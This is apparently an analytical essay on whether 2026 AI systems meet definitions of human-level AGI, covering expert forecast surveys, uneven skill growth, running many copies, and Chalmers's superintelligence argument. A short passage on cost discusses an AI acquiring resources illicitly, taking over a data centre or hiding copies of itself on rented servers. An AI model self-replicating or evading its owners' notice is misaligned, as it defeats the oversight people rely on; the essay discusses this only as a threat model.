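If the standard means doing as well as an average adult on short text tasks, the systems of 2026 meet it easily. Astra answers science questions and solves mathematical problems that most people couldn't begin, and it also beats the average person at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles. It still makes some mistakes that a ten-year-old wouldn't, but a system can make such mistakes and still do much better than a typical adult on average. Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an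 open-ended range of tasks. But his argument is only about breadth, and the standard also requires skill.

The systems of 2026 probably don't meet the standard if it requires the level of an average adult in every mental faculty. They are most likely to fail at retaining what they learn over days and weeks. Nobody seems to have published a full profile of Astra on either of the lists of ten faculties discussed earlier, so it may have other weaknesses too. If the standard requires only "nearly every" faculty, Astra might pass despite one weakness, or because a tester counted its notes as memory. Such a pass wouldn't mean much, because so many other abilities depend on learning from experience.

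The systems of 2026 don't meet the standard if it means doing the work of a competent person in most occupations. A system that scores well below full marks on realistic office tasks, and lower still on longer workflows, isn't ready to take over most office jobs, though a human baseline on the same tasks would make this conclusion firmer. Manual occupations, which Nilsson's employment test includes, are even further away. A competent worker also stays within the limits of the job. Companies can't yet assume that AI systems will do this, since OpenAI abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

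The research firm Forrester nevertheless announced that AGI had arrived, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its first stage of AGI requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". That description might reasonably fit Astra, but it leaves out the breadth that the typical-human standard requires, since it would also fit a good apprentice bookkeeper who knew nothing else.

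### Why people disagree more now

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that disputes over a vague boundary grow as one gets near it. Nobody argues about whether a man with a full head of hair is bald, but people may disagree as his hair thins. If AGI has a boundary of this kind, we should expect sensible people to disagree about systems close to it, and their disagreement doesn't make the term meaningless.

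The dispute is only weak evidence that AI is close to the boundary, because people also disagree when they have money at stake or use a word in different ways. Marcus requires eight of ten demanding tasks and Huang named no test, so they could disagree about almost any impressive system, however far it was from human level. The dispute also dates back to at least 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, declared that AGI had arrived, although the best models were then far weaker than Astra. Either the boundary is wide enough to take years to cross, or people can start arguing about it long before AI reaches it.

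## When do experts expect it, and how much depends on the wording?

In several surveys since 2012, AI researchers have estimated when machines will reach something like human level. The surveys' dates for a 50 per cent chance range from 2040 to 2164. The surveys defined the level differently, but they also had different respondents and took place in different years, so the definitions can't account for the whole range.

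### The typical-human wording

Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when a machine would match a typical human in most professions, and 170 replied (31 per cent). The median dates were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance that such a machine would exist, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. These medians exclude people who answered "never", who made up only 4 per cent of replies for the 50 per cent date but about one in six for the 90 per cent date. Including them would make the 90 per cent date later than 2075.

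People who had attended conferences on AGI strongly influenced the date of 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. Among the other three groups, the median was 2048 for participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The AGI group also had the highest response rate, at 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the Greek association.

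Sceptics may have been less willing to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't answered, and three then did. Their predicted dates were not noticeably later than everyone else's, but three people are too few to rule out a bias.

In early 2017, Toby Walsh asked 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news site, The Conversation, when AI would meet the same definition. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers.

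Walsh's AI researchers gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but both surveys used the same definition, so it can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the AGI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's sample, since Walsh's researchers were only 11 years later than the most-cited authors in that sample. The rest of the questionnaire may also have mattered. Walsh first asked people whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. Only 6 per cent of the experts said civil engineers were at risk, compared with 30 per cent of the readers surveyed. Someone who has just said that engineers, economists and technical writers are safe for twenty years may be reluctant to predict a machine that does most jobs soon after that.

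### Every task and every occupation

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the first in the series of surveys that journalists quote most. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports replies from 352 (21 per cent) of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

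This definition is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to do every task, not just most professions, and to do it better and more cheaply than people. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, adds that it goes beyond intellectual tasks to include plumbing. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of meeting it within 45 years, or by 2061.

That is the same date Walsh's AI researchers gave for the easier definition a few months later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* is inconsistent about how the two surveys compare. It calls Walsh's question "almost identical" to its own in one place, but elsewhere it calls the definition he borrowed less demanding and says that surveys using such definitions should produce earlier dates. One explanation for the matching dates is that respondents skim the definition and give a date for human-level AI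 as they already imagine it.

People seem to give later dates for harder tasks when they can see several at once. In a 2009 poll that Müller and Bostrom summarise, 21 people at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The 15 years between the first and last dates is a small gap for tasks that differ so much in difficulty.

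Another group of respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They put it about 122 years away, 77 years later than the estimate for HLMI.

Logically, full automation should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in any job, whether a surgeon's or a shop assistant's. That includes deciding what to do next, since it is hard to see why this wouldn't count as a task. Full automation could even come first, because some tasks aren't part of anyone's job.

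The same oddity appears in the forecasts for AI research, where the answers imply that machines will do everything better than people decades before they can do an AI researcher's job. Respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI 74 years away, but gave a median of 124 years for automating the job of an AI researcher. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years.

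The gap has persisted in every later survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the next one, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table gives the dates for a 50 per cent chance:

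| Survey taken | Replies (response rate) | HLMI: every task | Full automation: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 after exclusions (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2016 gap is 75 years here and not 77 because Grace and colleagues later gave the date for full automation as 2136.)

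Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go, before they answered the question on full automation. The second difference seems more likely to matter, because a respondent asked about "every task" may picture ordinary tasks, while someone who has just been thinking about midwives or trial lawyers has a hard case in mind.

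### How a question can move the date without changing the definition

The surveys also asked for the same forecast in two ways. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, the respondents who gave years put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, although a consistent forecaster would give compatible answers to both questions. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Müller and Bostrom's survey and Walsh's survey asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates.

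Turning the answers into a single date involves further choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) divides the process into two steps. Analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then combine everybody's curves. Suppose a researcher gives full automation a 5 per cent chance within 10 years, 10 per cent within 20 and 20 per cent within 50. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50 per cent, so that date comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The curves in these surveys also approach 100 per cent eventually, which assumes that full automation will happen at some point. Dates such as 2164 therefore depend partly on the method.

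Walsh's results have a similar weakness. The last year respondents could choose was 2100, followed by "After 2100" and "Never". He reports 2109 as the AI researchers' date for a 90 per cent chance, which must depend on an assumption about how long after 2100 people meant.

### Differences in who answered and when

Among respondents given the same definition in the 2016 survey, the largest difference between groups was regional. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America, which is twice the gap between the experts and the newspaper readers in Walsh's survey. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict people's dates. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

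In recent years, forecasts have depended even more on when the question was asked. The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers had apparently changed their minds, since the wording was essentially the same and the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest.

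The move to 2042 is harder to interpret. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and about one in ten replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate both GPT-5 and Astra, so 2042 reflects what researchers believed at the end of 2024.

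### Forecasts from 2026

More recent forecasts use several other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The definition of AGI in its June 2026 results requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

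The condition matters when comparing these dates with others. If the chance before 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 per cent, so the experts' date for an even chance is later than 2050. The question also depends on the panel's agreement, which could come some time after AGI arrives if people still argue about it as much as they do now. Questions about other people's judgements are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report after readers found an error involving such a question, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel.

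Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The easier question requires a single system to pass a set of fixed tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The harder one adds, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus forecast for AGI that fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so the forecast date for the harder question seems to have stopped getting earlier.

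The wording closest to the typical-human standard comes from a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the poll's definition as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In the poll, 22.3 per cent said such a system already existed, 24.3 per cent expected one within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected one in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected one in around 2029 to 2031.

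Hassabis estimated in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which Tom's Guide translates as 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Tom's Guide doesn't give his definition of AGI, so we can't tell whether he was predicting an easier or harder milestone than other forecasters. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. According to Portfolio, the leaders of the main AI companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on the institute's panel.

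The table arranges the definitions roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

| Definition | Who answered, and when | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes a set of fixed tests ("weakly general") | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | Cybernews poll, October 2026 | 2029–31 (middle respondent's expected date) |
| A harder set of tests, including robotics | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2032 |
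| Most professions, as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| The same | Walsh's AI researchers, 2017 | 2061 |
| Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th percentile | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2098 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 |

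Among the four forecasts from 2026, harder definitions go with later dates. The wording may explain this, but the groups also differ, and Metaculus users might have given an earlier date than the institute's experts for any definition. The last two rows are a better test of wording because both come from the same survey, and there the harder definition has the earlier date.

Experts disagree even when the question is precise. The institute's panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. This question leaves little room for argument about definitions, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts said 81 per cent and another quarter said 30.

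### The 2012–13 forecasts in hindsight

The first of Müller and Bostrom's dates, 2022, passed without a machine that could carry out most professions as well as the people in them. This is consistent with the forecast, which gave a 90 per cent chance that no such machine would exist by then. The other two dates are still in the future.

2040 looks cautious compared with current forecasts. At the end of 2024, researchers gave almost the same date for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much harder standard. They presumably would have given an earlier date for a machine that matches typical workers in most professions, although Walsh's results show that researchers don't always adjust their dates to the definition.

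Müller and Bostrom mention an old suspicion that AI forecasts cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. Their own result of 2040, about 27 years away at the time, fits that pattern, but the later surveys don't. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, a much larger drop than the eight years that had passed.

The 2012–13 respondents were less successful at predicting how machines would improve, so if their estimate of 2040 turns out to be about right, it will be partly by luck. Asked which approaches were likely to contribute most, 48 per cent picked cognitive science. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's language models, came fourth with 40 per cent, and large datasets came sixth with 36 per cent.

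Later respondents also had trouble predicting the order of events. In October 2023, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Less than three years later, Astra solved nearly all the problems in a research-level mathematics benchmark. Such a large error about one domain is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of when AI will match humans in nearly all domains.

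## Would a human-level AI be only human-level?

An AI system first meets the typical-human standard when it catches up with the typical adult in the last domain it needs. By then it would probably be much better than a typical adult in most other domains, and its developers might be able to run it at many times human speed or run thousands of copies of it.

### Skills that improve at different rates

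Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, argues that the term "human-level" misleadingly suggests an AI that competes with people on an even footing. If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, those that reach human level first keep improving while the others catch up. For example, an AI that at least matched people at everything in 2015 would have been far better than them at arithmetic. The first machine with every human skill would therefore be what most people would call extremely superhuman.

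The gaps between a system's skills could become large. Suppose it has ten skills that each double every year and reach human level at equal intervals over eight years. When the tenth skill reaches human level, the first will have doubled eight more times, to 2⁸, or 256, times human level.

| Order of reaching human level | Years since then | Multiple of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 256 |
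| Third | 6.2 | 75 |
| Fifth | 4.4 | 22 |
| Seventh | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Ninth | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Tenth | 0 | 1 |

If nine skills out of ten count as "nearly all", the system qualifies as human-level almost eleven months earlier. At that point, its best skill is 138 times the typical human level and its worst is 54 per cent of it.

The size of the gap depends on how far apart in time the skills reach human level. If all ten did so within a single year, none would be more than twice the human level when the last one reached it. Developers can also narrow the gap by working on the system's weakest skills. But computers overtook people at arithmetic many decades ago, and the systems of 2026 still have trouble retaining what they learn, so eight years may be too short an estimate of the time between some pairs of skills.

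A multiple of 256 has a clear meaning for speed. If a person reads 250 words a minute, the machine would read 64,000, enough to finish a novel in about two minutes. On a test where a typical adult gets 80 per cent, it could mean a 256th as many errors, or one mistake in 1,280 questions instead of one in five, but it can't mean 256 times as many correct answers. Nobody knows what it would mean to be 256 times better at consoling a widow. Some skills also have a ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, where perfect play can't be improved.

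A system that far outperforms people at some tasks may still do little better than they do in a job that depends on its weakest skill. Suppose a wedding-planning system can draft contracts in seconds and compare every caterer in the county, but judges which caterers are reliable only as well as a typical person. It will produce better paperwork than a typical person would, but the caterer it chooses will be about as likely to fail to turn up.

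AI Impacts (2014) considered a looser definition, "competitive with a human", under which superhuman talents could make up for missing skills. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and in that sense even a microscope might be superhuman. It therefore kept the requirement that the AI be at least as good as a human, but warned that predictions about such an AI may come true before any system technically qualifies.

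### Human level at any cost, or at human cost

The typical-human standard also doesn't specify how much the machine may cost. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level, and distinguishes two meanings of the term. A machine is human-level at any cost if it can do what a person does, however expensive or slow it is. It is human-level at human cost if it is as cheap as a person and can take a person's place in the same situations. Grace thinks the any-cost version could plausibly come years earlier and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

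AI Impacts sorts the consequences of human-level AI by how much the machine costs. A human-level machine at any cost would raise the questions of how people will respond to it and whether it will acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. Only a machine that costs no more than a human would replace workers on a large scale, make the economy grow very fast, or let a legitimate AI project use its own systems to speed up its research.

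Cost also limits what a dangerous system could do, so the division isn't exact. If a machine needed $10 billion of computing a year, it would have to take over a very large data centre to run a second copy of itself, and the owners would probably notice. Copying itself would be much easier to hide for a machine that ran on a few rented servers.

How soon the any-cost machine would become affordable depends on its initial running cost. If running costs halved every year, a machine that cost $10 billion a year to run would take almost 18 years to become as cheap as a worker paid $50,000 a year. Astra cost roughly 27 times as much as a human tester on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and that gap would close in under five years at the same rate.

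AI can already do some work more cheaply than a person. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes how sixteen copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, which he calls a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself. The compiler was worse than an expert's, because the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with every optimisation switched off. A system that just met the typical-human standard might likewise be cheaper than people in some domains and far more expensive in others.

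### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*), a difference roughly like that between people and other animals.

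A system that had only just met the standard would not think better than humans in the last domain where it reached human level. But its developers could make it faster or run more copies of it without making it any smarter, because speed and the number of copies depend largely on hardware.

Bostrom expected AI to be fast partly because he estimated that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on his chapter. That doesn't mean a program would think ten million times faster, because one thought may take an enormous number of steps. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimates that the AI he imagines would run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world or the software it works with may slow it down. If a chemist spends half her time thinking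 and half waiting for reactions to finish, a mind that thought 100 times as fast would do her job only about twice as fast.

Speed is still more useful than numbers for many tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A group has an advantage if its members know different things, but copies of one system all start with the same knowledge.

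Bostrom also thought that a loosely organised group, however large, might be unable to solve some problems. In a passage from his book that Pollock quotes in *Superintelligence*, he describes these as problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can verify separately, perhaps including some scientific breakthroughs and much of philosophy. A typical mind running very fast might not solve them either.

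### How many copies could a developer run?

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. When training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run many copies at once:

copies = C / (T × r)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, T is the training time in seconds, and r is the number of operations per second that one copy needs to work at human speed.

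Suppose a computer cluster trains a human-level AI in 100 days using 10²⁷ operations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The same cluster could run about 116,000 copies of the AI if each needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 1.2 million if each needs 10¹⁴. The copies could run around the clock, so 116,000 of them would work as many hours a week as about 490,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

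These inputs are only illustrative. The value of r is especially uncertain because nobody has built a system that meets the standard and measured what it needs. The formula also assumes that the developer has no other use for the cluster, such as serving customers or training the next model.

Holden Karnofsky's version of the calculation, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), uses much more computing. He assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second to run each copy. The same amount of computing as training used could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He says this is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If training took 10²⁷ operations instead, the same calculation would give about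 320,000 copies for a year.

Karnofsky took his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but he assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. Substituting her figure for that input alone would reduce his estimate to about 30 million copies. But he says that using all her central assumptions would give a higher number than his.

Running copies faster leaves hardware for fewer of them. Roughly, a cluster that can run 116,000 copies at human speed could instead run 11,600 at ten times that speed. Amodei's estimates of both speed and numbers are high. He expects the computers used for training to run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies at ten times human speed would need almost nine times the computing capacity used to calculate the figure of 1.2 million above.

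Copies of an AI would have a large advantage over newly hired people because, as Aguirre points out in *Keep the Future Human*, developers can copy an AI along with any expertise it has acquired. A company could train one copy as a tax accountant and have 10,000 tax accountants the same afternoon. It is less clear whether the company could use them all. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, questions whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or find a use for them outside the sectors that suit large numbers of knowledge workers.

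### Copies share their mistakes

Adding typical minds to a group doesn't give it expertise. A thousand people who can't read Portuguese won't translate a Portuguese letter by voting on it. Running more copies of an AI helps more when each attempt has some chance of success and anyone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

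Attempts by copies are unlikely to be independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of N voters who are right, when each is right with probability p and any two have a correlation of ρ:

variance = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The variance shrinks towards zero as voters join if their votes are uncorrelated, but if the votes have a positive correlation ρ, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, which is the variance for 1/ρ independent voters. At a correlation of 0.2, 116,000 copies have about the same variance as five independent voters.

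Different AI models share many errors, and copies of one model share the most. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

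Some of the copies' mistakes cancel out. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations such as the number of piano tuners in a city. One model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around the model's own average, which could be wrong. If the true number is 300 and the model's guesses average 900, averaging the guesses of a million copies will give almost exactly 900. Copies are therefore good at correcting one another's slips but not a misconception they all share.

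### Work that copies can't divide

Some work has to happen in order. A builder can't put on the roof before the walls are up, however many people are waiting with tiles. If a share s of a job is serial in this way and n workers divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Copies | Times faster if 5% is serial | Times faster if 1% is serial |
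|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 17 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 116,000 | 20 | 100 |

If 5 per cent of the work must be done serially, the last 115,000 copies add almost nothing. Faster thinking would help with the serial part, unless that part consists of waiting for a physical process, such as concrete setting.

Carlini ran into this limit with his sixteen copies. They worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each copy could take a different one. Compiling Linux, however, was one large task, and every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy could look for bugs in a different part. How much of a job is serial can therefore depend on how well someone divides it.

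Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) with teams of agents. On financial analysis, a task that is easy to divide, the best team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. But teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each team member had less computing power to use. A company that added computers to run more copies of an AI would avoid part of that loss.

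Copies of an AI have so far had many of the coordination problems of human organisations, which Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid. A common goal doesn't settle which copy should do what. In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, fifty agents running the same model had three hours to build a civilisation in a video game, and four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one block of wheat. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents of equal rank at the software company Cursor slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for one another.

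Agents coordinated better when Lin had some of them plan and others carry out the plans, and hundreds could then work on one project for weeks. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, and that hundreds of its agents divided up the work without instructions during the attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. The coordination problems of early 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to later systems.

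### What large groups have gained

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that adding AI agents more often speeds up work than improves it. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed the biggest improvement between one agent and ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty within two hours, but the smaller groups caught up given more time. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the benefit of extra agents often shrinks very quickly on harder problems, though he wishes there were more data.

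The best-known large group of agents, numbering about 10,000, worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, credited the underlying model and said "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't paid for an experiment to test this.

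Brown may be right about the credit, but 10,000 agents working for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of continuous work. Even if nine-tenths of that work was duplicated, one copy would have needed a decade. At that scale the distinction between speed and ability matters less, because few people would wait ten years to see whether a single copy could do it. Researchers from Microsoft and Berkeley also found a task that only a team completed, even though a single agent had plenty of time. However, they tested only a few kinds of task.

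Running many copies of an AI seems to help less with originality. A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes an experiment in which almost 1,000 AI agents wrote 936 scientific studies in 12 weeks. AI judges rated a sample above comparable human papers for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00 out of ten) but below them for novelty (7.05 to 7.45). The agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. The difference in novelty is small, and AI judges may not be good at recognising new ideas, but the result fits the expectation that copies tend to think of the same things.

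Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how quickly the returns from adding agents diminish. In his model, n agents progress n^λ times as fast as one. He estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which is similar to economists' estimates for human teams. If that held for far larger groups, 116,000 copies would work between 340 and 3,500 times as fast as one. A project that would take one copy a year would take the group between two and a half hours and just over a day. But if 5 per cent of the project had to be done in sequence, it would take at least 18 days.

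## Does human-level AI lead to superintelligence?

The best-known argument that machines will go far beyond human intelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

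Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than the best engineers. A system that only just met the typical-human standard might be no better at designing AI than a typical adult, who can't do it at all. Anyone arguing from human-level AI therefore has to explain how AI gets from there to Good's starting point.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to fill this gap. He uses these terms:

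| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| AI++, or superintelligence | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |

His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards, unless a defeater intervenes.
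3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than a prediction of an intelligence explosion over a weekend. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because the improvements already happening in IQ scores and human culture would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers responds in *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which is well short of the gap between a mouse and a person.

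In Chalmers's argument, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a legal ban or a lack of interest. The definition doesn't cover everything that might prevent superintelligence, because the argument would then amount only to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If machines turn out to be incapable of designing better machines, for example, that doesn't count as a defeater, and the argument is wrong.

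Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to superintelligence are motivational. People might decide not to build AI that is smarter than humans, or such AI might decide not to build its successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, most of them thought the US government wouldn't stop the research, because stopping would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Someone who expects a successful ban can accept Chalmers's whole argument and still think superintelligence is unlikely.

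Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in their commentary that this second argument is weaker, because even if intelligence evolved on hardly any planets, intelligent beings would still find themselves on one where it had. Chalmers now relies mainly on the brain simulation argument.

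### From an average human to better than the best

An average human can't design an AI, so the second premise can't depend on the machine's own research. Chalmers instead argues that people will probably create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible because, in his example, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain in software may not be either, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. But programmers can usually improve a program, and a developer who trains a model can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

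Training language models is a good example of an extendible method, since developers have repeatedly improved it to produce better models. But Chalmers's definition guarantees only that extending such a method will produce a system more intelligent than the last one. That system may still not surpass the most intelligent human, so Chalmers is wrong to say it follows from his definition that extending the method will yield AI+.

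The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that his argument doesn't use extendible methods after that. This is a good reply if the gap between an average human and the best humans is small. If the gap is large, developers may need several new methods to cross it, and being able to improve the first one gives his argument less support.

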